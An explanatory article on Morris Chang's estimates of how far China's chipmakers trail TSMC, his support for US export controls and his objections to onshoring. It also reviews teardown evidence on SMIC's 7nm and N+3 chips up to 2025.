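# Morris Chang on US export controls and China's ability to catch up in chips

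## Background: Chang, TSMC and what it means to be years behind in chipmaking

Morris Chang (born 1931) founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's most advanced processor chips, including those that train and run large AI models. Since 2021 he has publicly estimated how many years mainland China's chipmakers trail his old company, and since 2022 he has commented on US efforts to hold them back. That gap matters for AI because the most capable models need very large numbers of advanced chips. A government that can decide who buys or makes those chips has some influence over who builds the models. Policy researchers call the use of this influence compute governance. Chang speaks as an industrialist, so any lesson for compute governance is an inference from what he says.

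### Chang and the foundry model

Chang grew up in China during the war with Japan and the civil war, left for the United States at 18 and studied at Harvard and MIT. In an *Oral History Interview* recorded in August 2007 by SEMI, the chip-industry association, he described joining Texas Instruments in 1958 and taking charge of a production line on which practically every transistor was a reject. After three months of changing the temperatures, pressures and other settings, he got 25 to 30 percent of the transistors to work. "Suddenly we were in business," he recalled. He became a US citizen in 1962, rose to run Texas Instruments' whole semiconductor business, and left after 25 years, feeling that the company had sidelined him. In 1985 he moved to Taiwan to head ITRI, the island's main industrial research institute.

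TSMC started work in 1987. Chang was chief executive until 2005 and again from 2009 to 2013, and he retired as chairman in 2018. In an April 2021 speech, which Kevin Xu translated for the newsletter *Interconnected*, he called himself a TSMC retiree with no authority inside the company, but he still has close ties to it. He told SEMI's interviewer that TSMC had been his chance to make some money personally, and in the 2021 speech he appealed to Taiwan's government and society to protect the company's advantages, with its chairman and its president among the guests. When he assesses mainland chipmakers, he is therefore judging rivals of a company he built and still defends. It is hard to say how this would affect his estimates, since pride might lead him to overstate its lead, but his appeal for support would be more persuasive if that lead looked fragile. He had a view on technology exports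 to China long before the present controls. Asked in 2007 whether Taiwan should allow chip technology to go there, he said it should perhaps be as strict as the United States, which he considered the strictest of the countries that coordinate such exports.

TSMC was the first pure foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own. When Chang proposed it, chip companies both designed and made their products. He told SEMI that Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, marketing or patents, and at best some potential in manufacturing, so he picked the business that needed only manufacturing. But customers were lacking, because existing chip companies would send a foundry only their leftovers and companies without factories hardly existed. Chang had seen a hint that such companies might emerge. In the 2021 speech, he said the entrepreneur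 Gordon Campbell had asked him for $50 million to start a chip company, then dropped the request because he had decided to skip manufacturing and needed only $5 million. From about 1991 these design-only firms multiplied, and TSMC grew with them.

The split let a company like Nvidia or Huawei design a leading chip without owning a factory. It also made such companies depend on a few foundries, which in turn depend on a few toolmakers. Chip manufacturing and toolmaking are both choke points, steps in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut off a buyer.

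### Nodes, light and yield

Chipmakers sort their technology into generations called process nodes, with names such as 16nm, 7nm and 5nm. The number used to be the size of a real feature on the chip in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but it is now a label. Philip Wong, then TSMC's head of research, told a 2019 conference that "these numbers are just numbers", like the model names of cars, DVHardware reported. Labels do not match across companies either. Intel's 10nm process packs transistors about as densely as the foundries' 7nm, according to ALD Financials' *TSMC ramps 7nm and details technology* (2018).

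A newer node still brings real gains. TSMC reports that its 7nm process has more than three times the logic density of an earlier 16nm process, and either runs 35 percent faster at the same power or uses 65 percent less power at the same speed. The power saving matters a great deal to anyone running thousands of AI chips on a limited electricity supply.

To make a chip, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the factory does this again for layer after layer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

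smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch they can print in one exposure is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36nm. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates this market, gives 38nm as the practical figure in *Light and lasers*. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5nm light and print far finer lines in a single exposure. Each machine produces this light by hitting falling droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second.

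A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 38nm through multiple patterning, which splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints them in turn, each in the gaps left by the one before. TSMC itself relied on this technique. Its first 7nm process went into volume production in the second quarter of 2018 without EUV, and only a later version, 7nm Plus, introduced EUV, on several layers. A competitor with good DUV machines could therefore reach 7nm without inventing anything, if it could learn to repeat what TSMC had done.

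A chipmaker with only DUV needs extra exposures to make leading-edge chips, and these bring extra errors. Multiple patterning at the leading edge takes up to twice as many exposures, needs longer to develop and leaves smaller margins of error, according to the trade article *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. Each pattern has to land within a few nanometres of its target, and one misplaced pattern can ruin the chip. If, for illustration, each additional exposure left 99 percent of the chips intact, about 90 percent would survive ten of them and 67 percent would survive forty. Each further node has finer layers and more layers that need splitting, so a maker with only DUV has to keep adding exposures while the tolerance shrinks. Intel had decades of experience at the leading edge, but it still pushed its 10nm node back to 2019 because of yield problems with multiple patterning, as ALD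 Financials noted. TSMC turned to EUV for the critical layers of its 5nm process to reduce that complexity.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, determines whether chipmaking is profitable. The cost of each working chip is the cost of the processed wafer divided by the number of good chips on it, so if a wafer costs twice as much and yields half as many good chips, each one costs four times as much. Large chips have lower yields because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest textbook model, yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of one square centimetre yields 82 percent and an AI accelerator of six square centimetres yields 30 percent. Makers can still sell some defective large chips by switching off the faulty parts. A government can cover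 the extra cost of low yields with subsidies, but the lost output is harder to replace because that takes more wafers and more machines.

### The controls up to October 2022

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is mainland China's largest foundry. Huawei, the country's largest maker of telecom equipment, designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and TSMC made the best of them until 2020.

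The block on EUV machines came first. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one EUV machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (2020) reports that US officials found no legal way to block the sale, because US parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, so they lobbied the Dutch government instead. It also reports that the licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, that the Dutch prime minister received a US intelligence report at the White House on 18 July, and that the Dutch government decided shortly afterwards not to renew the licence. ASML kept shipping older equipment to China and expected its sales there to rise. According to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026), in June 2026 the company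 denied a US suggestion that an EUV machine might be running in China and said it had never shipped one there. Nobody has published evidence for the US claim.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations to which nobody may export listed US goods or technology without a licence. Huawei could still send its designs to foreign foundries. A year later the department closed that route by requiring foreign foundries that used certain US equipment to get a licence before supplying chips of Huawei's design, according to its *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May 2020 and set 14 September as the last day for deliveries, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020), and Huawei had to turn to SMIC. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest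 customer, with 14 percent of its 2019 sales, so TSMC has money at stake in the controls its founder comments on.

In December 2020 SMIC joined the Entity List too, on milder terms. Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China* explains that the Commerce Department would by default refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV, and would judge everything else case by case. A Commerce official called this a "forward-looking technology redline" and said SMIC would certainly need a US tool to reach production at 10nm and below, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). But much of the equipment that makes 28nm or 14nm chips can also make 7nm chips with multiple patterning, so it was not "uniquely required" for the advanced nodes and fell under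 case-by-case review. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7nm chip from SMIC.

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued much broader rules on 7 October 2022. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) summarises them. The rules required a licence for US items going to any factory in China that makes logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16nm, 14nm or below, with similar thresholds for memory chips. Applications would face a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories and case-by-case review for foreign-owned ones. The licence requirement now depended on the factory rather than the tool, which fixed the weakness in SMIC's listing for future sales but did not affect machines already installed. The rules also covered parts that Chinese firms would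 need to build their own chipmaking equipment.

A second set of restrictions applied to finished chips. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) gives two thresholds: more than 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both, so a designer could avoid it by slowing the connection alone. The controls also reached foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, and supercomputers above a set size. The last main restriction required "US persons" to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China. The term covers citizens, including Chang, as well as permanent residents, US companies and anyone inside the United States.

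The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gave a military purpose for the controls. It said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design weapons, including nuclear ones, and monitor its citizens, and that the bureau meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips or further develop AI for these uses. Kendler also described a change of strategy. The United States had been content with a "relative" advantage in advanced chips, but would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible". By that standard, the length of the lead is one measure of the controls' success. The Netherlands and Japan added controls on their own chipmaking tools in 2023, and from that September the Dutch controls required a licence to export ASML's more advanced DUV machines.

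### Measuring the lag

Estimates of the lead, Chang's among them, usually come in years. One way to make them comparable is a subtraction:

lag = current year − year in which TSMC first mass-produced the best node the Chinese maker has now

The dates for 5nm and 3nm come from TSMC's 2020 and 2022 annual reports. The figures below are in whole calendar years.

| Chinese maker's best node | TSMC's first volume production | Lag in 2026 |
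|---|---|---|
| 7nm | second quarter of 2018 | 8 years |
| 5nm | second quarter of 2020 | 6 years |
| 3nm | second half of 2022 | 4 years |

A chipmaker that stays a fixed number of years behind TSMC is advancing as fast as TSMC did. For example, a company that reached 7nm in 2023 was five years behind, and to stay five years behind it would need to reach 5nm by 2025 and 3nm by 2027, the same two-year steps that TSMC took. If it is still at 7nm in 2025, it is seven years behind, although its factories work as well as before, because the gap grows by a year for every year it stays at the same node.

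The formula is rough because it counts a 7nm chip the same whether the yield is 90 percent or 30, and because it relies on labels that companies use differently. A five-year lag also does not mean the follower will match today's frontier in five years, because TSMC advanced beyond 7nm with EUV machines that Chinese chipmakers cannot buy.

Chang saw firsthand how Taiwan fell further behind in chipmaking. He told SEMI that when Taiwan licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1975, it was about one generation behind the leaders. After twelve years of work at the research institute ITRI, it was two and a half generations behind, because ITRI had no real commercial business and firms like Intel and Texas Instruments were advancing faster. TSMC started from that position in 1987 and later took the lead. It had a growing number of foreign customers to pay for each new node, and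 it could buy the best lithography machines on the market.

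## Chang's estimates and his view of the controls, from 2021 onward

### Before the October 2022 rules, and just after

On 21 April 2021 Chang, then 89, spoke in Taipei at a forum that Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* hosted for officials, business leaders and journalists. He said that after 20 years and tens of billions of dollars in subsidies, mainland chip manufacturing was still more than five years behind TSMC, the company he had built. He put the mainland one to two years behind the United States and Taiwan in the design of logic chips, which process data rather than store it, and called it "not yet a rival". Xu (2021), in an analysis of the speech, noted that Chang spent less than a minute of the hour on China. The competitor he took seriously was Samsung of South Korea.

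The Chinese text that Xu printed beside the translation says *wu nian yishang*, "five years or more". The Taipei Times kept this meaning with "at least five years", but the South China Morning Post's *TSMC founder Morris Chang says China’s semiconductor industry still five years behind* (2021) reported Chang's minimum as simply five years.

Chang said this eighteen months before the United States restricted most advanced chipmaking equipment, so the October 2022 rules cannot explain the gap he described. Earlier measures may explain some of it, since SMIC had never received an EUV machine. The smaller gap in design also fits the position of Huawei, which at the time could design a leading chip but had lost the foundry that made it.

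Chang's early comments on Washington's plans were about its efforts to bring chip factories back to the US. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, he told her that these plans were "incredibly naive", according to Taiwan News. TSMC was nevertheless building a factory in Phoenix, Arizona, and Chang spoke there on 6 December 2022, according to a photo caption in OPB's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan* (2025). He said, "Globalization is almost dead and free trade is almost dead." This was two months after the new export rules, but the remark doesn't show whether he approved of them. That same month, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, warned against excessive export controls, Fortune (2022) reported.

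### The March 2023 forum

Chang gave his opinion of the controls on 16 March 2023, at a semiconductor forum organised by Taiwan's *CommonWealth Magazine*. He shared the stage with Chris Miller, a Tufts University historian who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the industry. CommonWealth's own record is an episode of the Taiwanology podcast, *TSMC founder talks chips with Chris Miller*, whose summary calls the hour-long conversation "mostly peaceful and nostalgic". Butler (2023), who was in the audience, posted detailed notes during the conversation. The notes are mostly paraphrase, so small differences in wording from the press reports do not mean much.

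In Butler's notes, Chang puts China "at least 5 or 6 years" behind Taiwan in manufacturing technology. He reasons that Chinese companies were struggling to make their most advanced chip, which TSMC had been making easily five or six years earlier.

This method compares two different stages of production. A chipmaker first produces a new chip with difficulty and at low yield, and later learns to make it easily. If TSMC was already comfortable making the chip five or six years before the forum, it must have first produced it even earlier. The gap between the two first productions would therefore be longer than the figure Chang gave, which is a good reason to say "at least".

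The dates fit only loosely, though. Five to six years before the forum was March 2017 to March 2018, and TSMC did not begin volume production of 7nm chips until the second quarter of 2018, so it could not yet have been making them with ease. Chang does not name the chip in Butler's notes. He either had an older node in mind or was speaking in round numbers. If he did mean 7nm, subtracting 2018 from 2023 gives a lag of five years, the bottom of his range.

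Chang's two estimates are both minimums, so they do not establish a trend. His figure rose by a year at most over almost two years. Taken literally, that would mean Chinese chipmakers were advancing at about half of TSMC's pace or better, which is not how most people understood the estimates. But the true gap could have grown by much more than the difference between the two figures.

Press reports again differed on the estimate. The Reuters report that TechCentral carried gave "at least five or six years". An early Reuters bulletin by Wu and Goh, *TSMC’s founder says he supports US efforts to slow China’s chip advances*, omitted "at least", and the Taipei Times gave simply six years.

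Chang said the United States had started to practise industrial policy on chips, and that part of this policy was to slow China down. "I really have no quarrel with that," he said in the video that TEGNA distributed, adding that he might even say he supported it. *TSMC founder backs US move to curb China's chip development* (Yip, 2023) reported that this was the first time he had openly backed the policy, and that he did not elaborate. He did mention specific measures when he argued that globalization in chips was dead, telling the audience to look at how the United States had "embargoed" China and at the Entity List. According to Techzine's *TSMC founder supports US China strategy*, he continued, "I agree with that."

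Techzine quotes Chang as calling free trade dead, while in the Reuters report he says it was "not quite that dead" but in danger. Butler's notes contain both remarks, one shortly after the other, so Chang probably corrected himself.

### His case against onshoring

Chang had no such sympathy for the other half of US policy, moving chip production to the United States (onshoring) or to friendly countries (friend-shoring). The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered subsidies for this purpose. He told the forum that the United States already had 39 percent of the chip supply chain, including many of its choke points, and 11 percent of manufacturing. He questioned what the Act was supposed to achieve. He thought raising the US share of manufacturing to 30 or 40 percent would be a very large undertaking, but that a small amount, maybe 2 percent, would be enough to secure an essential supply for national security.

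Chang also complained that friend-shoring left Taiwan out. He said US officials kept describing the island as too dangerous to rely on for chips, and he called this "Taiwan's dilemma". The US government was holding back Taiwan's main rival on the mainland, but it also wanted to depend less on Taiwan.

He also objected to the cost of making chips in the United States. He had once estimated that it would be 50 percent higher than in Taiwan, but he now said this was too low and that the cost might be double. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2023) stated this more strongly, as "at least twice", and mentioned analysts with higher estimates still. Others thought he was far too pessimistic. *Chip Globalization Is Over and Sanctions Work, Says TSMC Founder* (Nenni) reposted Bloomberg's report on an industry website, where one participant in the discussion cited a 2021 estimate by the cost analyst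 Scotten Jones. Jones had put the extra cost of TSMC's wafers at 7 percent if the company built a US site as large as its Taiwanese ones, and at 17 percent for the smaller site it was planning. Several participants argued that a chip factory's biggest expense is its machines, which cost about the same everywhere, and that wages are a small part of the cost of a wafer. Others replied that companies would not have spent decades building factories abroad to save so little.

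Chang would probably answer the argument about machines by saying that it matters how well people run them. He told the forum that in 1981 Texas Instruments sent him to find out why its new factory in Japan had twice the yield of its Houston factory. In Japan, 3 to 4 percent of operators left each year, compared with 15 to 20 percent in the United States. The Houston factory could not find enough maintenance staff, and its equipment ran 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in Japan. If the differences in yield and running time applied to identical machines, the Japanese factory would produce three times as many working chips. This is evidence that location can matter a great deal, but it was more than forty years old and concerned operators doing work that modern factories have largely automated.

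He worried about higher costs because chips had spread into everything as they got cheaper. He recalled that a transistor used to cost two or three dollars and now cost perhaps a billionth of a dollar. If costs went up, he said, the spread of chips would stop or slow considerably.

### Choke points and decoupling, July to October 2023

On 4 July 2023 Chang told a Taiwanese business association that China's heavy subsidies and its goal of self-sufficiency in chips by 2025 had alerted the United States to the need for countermeasures, DIGITIMES reported. He described the two countries as being in a "Thucydides trap", the theorized tendency of a rising power and an established one to drift into war. He said governments now allowed trade only if it did not harm their security or their technological and economic leadership, and asked whether that could still be called globalization.

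A month later Chang made his strongest claim about what the controls could do. He told the *New York Times*, for a profile published on 4 August, *The Chip Titan Whose Life's Work Is at the Center* (Mozur and Liu, 2023), that "we" controlled all the choke points, by which he meant the United States and chipmaking allies such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He said there was really nothing China could do if they wanted to choke it. He also made clear that he saw himself as an American.

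Chang's estimates in years describe how far behind Chinese factories are today, whereas control of the choke points is the power to withhold equipment and materials from them in the future. That power works only if several governments with different commercial interests agree to use it. Chang's claim included an "if" and concerned what the allies could do, which was much more than they were doing.

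In October he spoke three times in two weeks. On 14 October he addressed employees at TSMC's annual sports day, the first since the pandemic. According to the Taipei Times (2023), he said the decline of free trade would bring the company more competitors, and he named Singapore and the Japanese island of Kyushu, which has plenty of water and power. In his account, the danger to TSMC came from friendly governments with their own industrial policies. Chen, in *TSMC founder Morris Chang sounds alarm on shrinking competitiveness amid eroding globalization*, reported his view that the emphasis on national security had eroded free trade in the industry and might also erode TSMC's edge. On 24 October Chang gave a talk at MIT on why Taiwan had led chip manufacturing for so long, which Dizikes (2023) covered in *Morris Chang ’52, SM ’53 describes the secrets of semiconductor success*.

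Two days later, at the Asia Society in New York, Chang talked about the harm from the split between the US and Chinese economies. Washington had tightened its rules again earlier that month, after Huawei released a phone with a new Chinese-made chip. Evertiq's *TSMC founder* quotes him as saying, "I think that decoupling will ultimately slow down everybody." He thought it was achieving its immediate purpose of slowing China down. He worried that countries seemed to be "mad at each other", and hoped this would not lead to anything more serious. Razdan's *TSMC founder Morris Chang’s major worry* describes decoupling as the thing that came closest to keeping Chang up at night.

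Chang offered no measurements to support either half of this judgment. He estimated that the mainland was more than five years behind before the October 2022 rules and at least five or six years behind after them. These estimates do not show how much of the gap the rules caused. They are also not evidence that the rules were slowing China, though he may well have been right that they were.

### 2024 to 2026

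At the next sports day, on 26 October 2024, Chang said, "Free trade of semiconductors, particularly the most advanced semiconductors, has died," according to Bloomberg's *TSMC Faces Severe Challenges as Free Trade Falters, Founder Says* (2024). Two years earlier, he had said it was "almost" dead. He expected TSMC to face its "most severe" challenges soon, and saw the main problem as how to keep growing without free trade in chips. Taiwan News reported that he also congratulated the staff on another record year, so the loss of free trade had evidently not yet hurt TSMC's results.

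Chang missed TSMC's sports day on 8 November 2025 because of health problems, according to *Jensen Huang joins TSMC sports day as Morris Chang misses event* (Chen and Hsiao, 2025). His old remarks still circulate. On 5 November 2026, *Quote of the day by TSMC founder Morris Chang* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented his "almost dead" line from Phoenix, which was by then almost four years old. His estimate of "five or six years" should likewise be counted from March 2023, even when it appears in a recent article.

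### Why he expected the lead to last

In the 2021 speech, Chang gave three reasons for Taiwan's strength in manufacturing. First, Taiwan has many good engineers, technicians and operators who are willing to make a career in a factory, and TSMC loses only 3 or 4 percent of its staff a year. Second, the managers are local, and he believed that managers who are first-class at home may not be first-class abroad. He cited his own experience, saying that after his American career, running something much smaller in Taiwan made his head spin. Third, TSMC can move thousands of engineers between its three main sites by high-speed rail and motorway without their families having to move house, and he asked how that could be done in Arizona.

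In March 2023, Chang again gave work culture as the reason. He said that if a machine breaks down at one in the morning, an American factory repairs it the next morning, while a Taiwanese factory has it running by two. The Taiwanese engineer's wife, he said, asks what is going on, hears that something broke, and goes back to sleep.

These arguments all concern the United States and apply poorly to mainland China, which has high-speed rail, many engineers, and managers who work in their own country and language. Chang considered Samsung dangerous because South Korea has the same advantages as Taiwan, and by that standard the mainland should have been dangerous too. In 2021 he said it had failed to catch up after 20 years of subsidies, but he did not explain why.

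His other remarks suggest a better explanation, which is that process technology improves as the same people solve one problem after another in the same place, with suppliers close by. In the 2021 speech he noted that ASML and the large American toolmakers run service bases, training centres and research laboratories in Taiwan, and that TSMC had brought them there. A foundry also learns from its customers, because making hundreds of different designs exposes it to more problems, which it is paid to solve. At the forum he repeated a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that TSMC had learned to dance with 400 partners while Intel had always danced alone. On this view, subsidies buy machines and buildings but not the experience of running them, which would explain his low opinion of what China got for its money.

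He also tended to play down what governments can do. He told Miller that *Chip War* probably overstated the state's part in founding TSMC. He said Taiwan's government had been a reluctant investor and, once the company went public in 1994, the government "couldn't sell" its 48 percent stake fast enough. Still, he acknowledged that about 120 of TSMC's first employees came from ITRI, the state research institute, so the company started with a team trained at public expense.

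One weakness in the argument from learning is that people can take their experience with them. Liang Mong-song and Chiang Shang-yi, both former senior executives of TSMC, held top positions at SMIC when Chang gave the 2021 speech. Xu read Chang's dismissal of the mainland as partly aimed at them. Chang's belief that managers are less effective when they move abroad might explain why the two would achieve less there, but a Taiwanese engineer in Shanghai faces a much smaller change of language and habits than Chang did when he left New York for Taiwan.

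Dependence on foreign tools is the reason that applies most directly to China, and Chang stressed it in the *New York Times* interview. Miller told journalists after the forum that Japan's and Taiwan's chip industries succeeded where the Soviet Union's failed largely because they were part of an international supply chain, and that this path was no longer open to China. If tools keep the mainland behind, Taiwan's lead depends at least as much on export policy as on its engineers working at night. The lead would last as long as the allies kept up the controls and Chinese toolmakers failed to build substitutes.

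### Can he support the controls and mourn free trade?

Chang supported the export controls but regretted restrictions on trade, sometimes in the same answer. In March 2023 the two positions were easy to reconcile, because he supported slowing China down and the rising costs he warned about came mainly from moving factories out of Taiwan, which he opposed.

By October 2023, Chang was saying that decoupling would slow everybody. The controls are a large part of decoupling, so he was supporting something that he expected to do general harm. That can still be reasonable if the security benefit outweighs the harm. He backed the aim of slowing China, but in the reported remarks he never said what the benefit was or how much slower progress he would accept to get it.

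His views also closely match the interests of the company he founded. Controls on China hold back a rival of TSMC, while onshoring pushes TSMC into expensive factories abroad and makes Taiwan less necessary to the United States, its protector. He also has a lot of money at stake. *張忠謀95歲生日領股息7.5億*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN on his 95th birthday in July 2026, calculated that if he had sold no TSMC shares since retiring, he would own about 125 million and receive about NT$750 million from a single quarterly dividend.

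Chang's financial interest in TSMC does not fully explain his view of the controls. TSMC lost its second-largest customer, Huawei, because of them, and in 2024 Chang linked the end of free trade to the difficulty of growing. A founder concerned only with his shares might have warned against going too far, as Wei, who was responsible for the company's sales, did.

Few people know more than Chang about how long it takes to turn a process that barely works into one that makes money, and he ran TSMC or chaired its board through most of the years he used for comparison. He knows much less about Chinese chipmakers. He retired in 2018, before SMIC tried to reach 7nm, and he has not described any inside knowledge of its factories. He was speaking from experience when he said that TSMC had once made a chip with ease, but his claim that Chinese companies were making it "with difficulty" was an outsider's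 judgment, which can be tested against evidence from the chips.

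## What Chinese chipmakers have produced, from the first 7nm chip to 2026

### The first 7nm chips

SMIC was already making 7nm chips before the October 2022 rules. In July 2022 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and sells its analysis, found one in the MinerVA7, a Bitcoin mining machine. SMIC had made it on a process known as N+1. A mining chip is a relatively easy product to start with. This one lacked the embedded memory that phone and computer processors need, and TechInsights noted that variations in the process mattered less because production runs were small. It also mentioned that the process had suffered from yield problems.

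A chip that was much harder to make followed a year later. Huawei released its Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023, and in September TechInsights reported that SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a second-generation 7nm process called N+2. The die (the piece of silicon itself) measured 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made at 5nm. The analysts recognised SMIC's work from features on the die, then measured the spacing of the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. The spacing was finer than in SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than in the 5nm chips they had examined.

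The similar sizes are a little misleading, because a 7nm die fits fewer transistors than a 5nm die of the same area. Huawei seems to have left out some components to make room. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, note that the Kirin 9000 had three cores for AI tasks and its successors on N+2 had two, probably to save area.

SMIC used multiple patterning instead of EUV, as TSMC and Intel had before it. Dick James wrote in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the idea that 7nm required EUV came from the media and politicians, though he expected SMIC's production to be slower and its yields lower without it.

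A teardown gives good evidence of a finished chip's dimensions and layout and, from the shape of the lines, of whether the maker used double or quadruple patterning. It doesn't directly reveal the wavelength of the light used to print the chip. Ahmad and Wagner declined to attribute any layer to EUV from their cross-sections, even in a TSMC chip. The belief that SMIC had no EUV machine therefore rests on the export record. A teardown also doesn't show how many other chips SMIC threw away, what the chip cost to make or how many more SMIC could make.

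Some commentators put the yield at only 10 percent, but other estimates were far higher. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called the 10 percent figure nonsense and cited Chinese sources who reported about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's rate on its 5nm and 6nm processes. Under the simple yield formula, that rate gives a yield of 86 percent for a die of 107 mm², and a 10 percent yield would require about fifteen times as many defects. Patel and his co-authors also argued that the chip's structures looked uniform and that performance varied little from phone to phone, but admitted that none of this was conclusive. The share of chips that worked but missed their speed or power targets remained unknown.

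### Did the controls fail?

Patel and colleagues thought the chip made it "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing. The United States had tried to limit Chinese logic chips to 16nm or 14nm, but SMIC was selling 7nm ones in volume. They blamed the design and enforcement of the rules. ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980i, the DUV machine that TSMC had used to expand its 7nm production. They also alleged that SMIC had bought other equipment for 28nm chips and then used it to make 7nm ones.

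The same chip came five years after TSMC's first 7nm chips, which fits Chang's March 2023 estimate that China was at least five or six years behind. Chang had never predicted that SMIC would stay at 14nm, so the controls could fail to keep it there without proving him wrong. The Bitcoin chip also shows that SMIC had worked out the basics of 7nm before the October rules.

Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, was the first to propose immersion lithography, which ASML's best DUV machines use. He told Bloomberg that SMIC should be able to reach 5nm with the ASML machines it already had, and that the United States couldn't completely prevent China from improving. He advised Washington to focus on keeping its lead in chip design. The South China Morning Post published the interview as *Huawei, SMIC chip advances cannot be stopped by 'futile' US sanctions*.

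Lin was talking about controls that left SMIC with a large stock of good machines, whereas Chang had the allies' full power in mind when he said, about two months earlier, that China could do nothing if they wanted to choke it. The two claims therefore need not conflict, though they sound contradictory. Patel and colleagues accepted both ideas, considering the existing controls a failure but believing the allies could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks" by also withholding immersion machines, repairs, light-sensitive coatings and much else.

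The usual reply to Lin is that SMIC could make 5nm chips this way, but only at a high cost. Patel and colleagues estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs at 5nm by 55 to 60 percent. Since lithography was about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, the whole wafer would cost a little under 20 percent more, which is quite affordable with subsidies. Lower yield is the greater danger. If yield also halved, each good chip would cost about 2.4 times as much. James thought China might accept such higher costs for national security, and that multiple patterning could take SMIC to 5nm and potentially 3nm.

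### Three years, six years or ten

In 2024 estimates of the lag ranged from three years to more than ten, largely because people were measuring different things.

The lowest estimate came from Hiroharu Shimizu, head of the Tokyo teardown company TechanaLye, in a Nikkei article that KrASIA ran as *China's chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows*. Shimizu compared the SMIC-made Kirin 9010, from Huawei's Pura 70 Pro of April 2024, with the TSMC-made Kirin 9000 in a Huawei phone from 2021. The two performed about equally well, although the newer die was 10 percent larger, so he concluded that SMIC was approaching a level three years behind TSMC. His comparison covers only the performance of chips that reached customers, so it leaves out yield and credits SMIC for the skill of Huawei's designers. The gap also depends on which phone is used, since the Kirin 9000 dates from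 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, and counting from then would make it four years.

Chris Miller, the historian who had shared a stage with Chang, judged the gap by manufacturing process. Taiwan News reported in December 2024 that he put Huawei's latest phone chip five to six years behind because TSMC had introduced the same kind of process in 2018. He added that the chip had about a third of the computing power of TSMC's. If computing power doubles every two years, as he assumed, a threefold gap takes just over three years to develop. Miller's figure for computing power therefore agrees with Shimizu's estimate, and they disagree mostly about whether to measure the manufacturing process or the chip's performance.

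Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, gave the highest estimate of TSMC's lead. When a legislator asked him about the Nikkei article, he said TSMC should be at least ten years ahead, particularly now that it could make 2nm chips (Shan, 2024, *China is 10 years behind Taiwan on chips*). Production dates show a smaller gap, since TSMC's 7nm process was only six years old. Ten years makes more sense as a forecast of how long SMIC would need to reach 2nm, which could easily take that long or longer without EUV. Wu also had a reason to be reassuring, as a minister answering in the legislature.

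The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that China was five years behind in manufacturing advanced logic chips and two years behind in designing them, according to Evertiq's *China is 5 years behind global chip leaders, says report*. Chang had given nearly the same figures in 2021.

### SMIC's third-generation process

For more than two years after the Mate 60 Pro, nobody found a finer SMIC process in a product. Huawei's new laptop was rumoured in 2025 to have a 5nm chip, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that the chip was 7nm. SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared that December in the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 Pro Max phone. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) called it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later,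 TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) was more favourable, describing performance "approaching 5nm-class technology".

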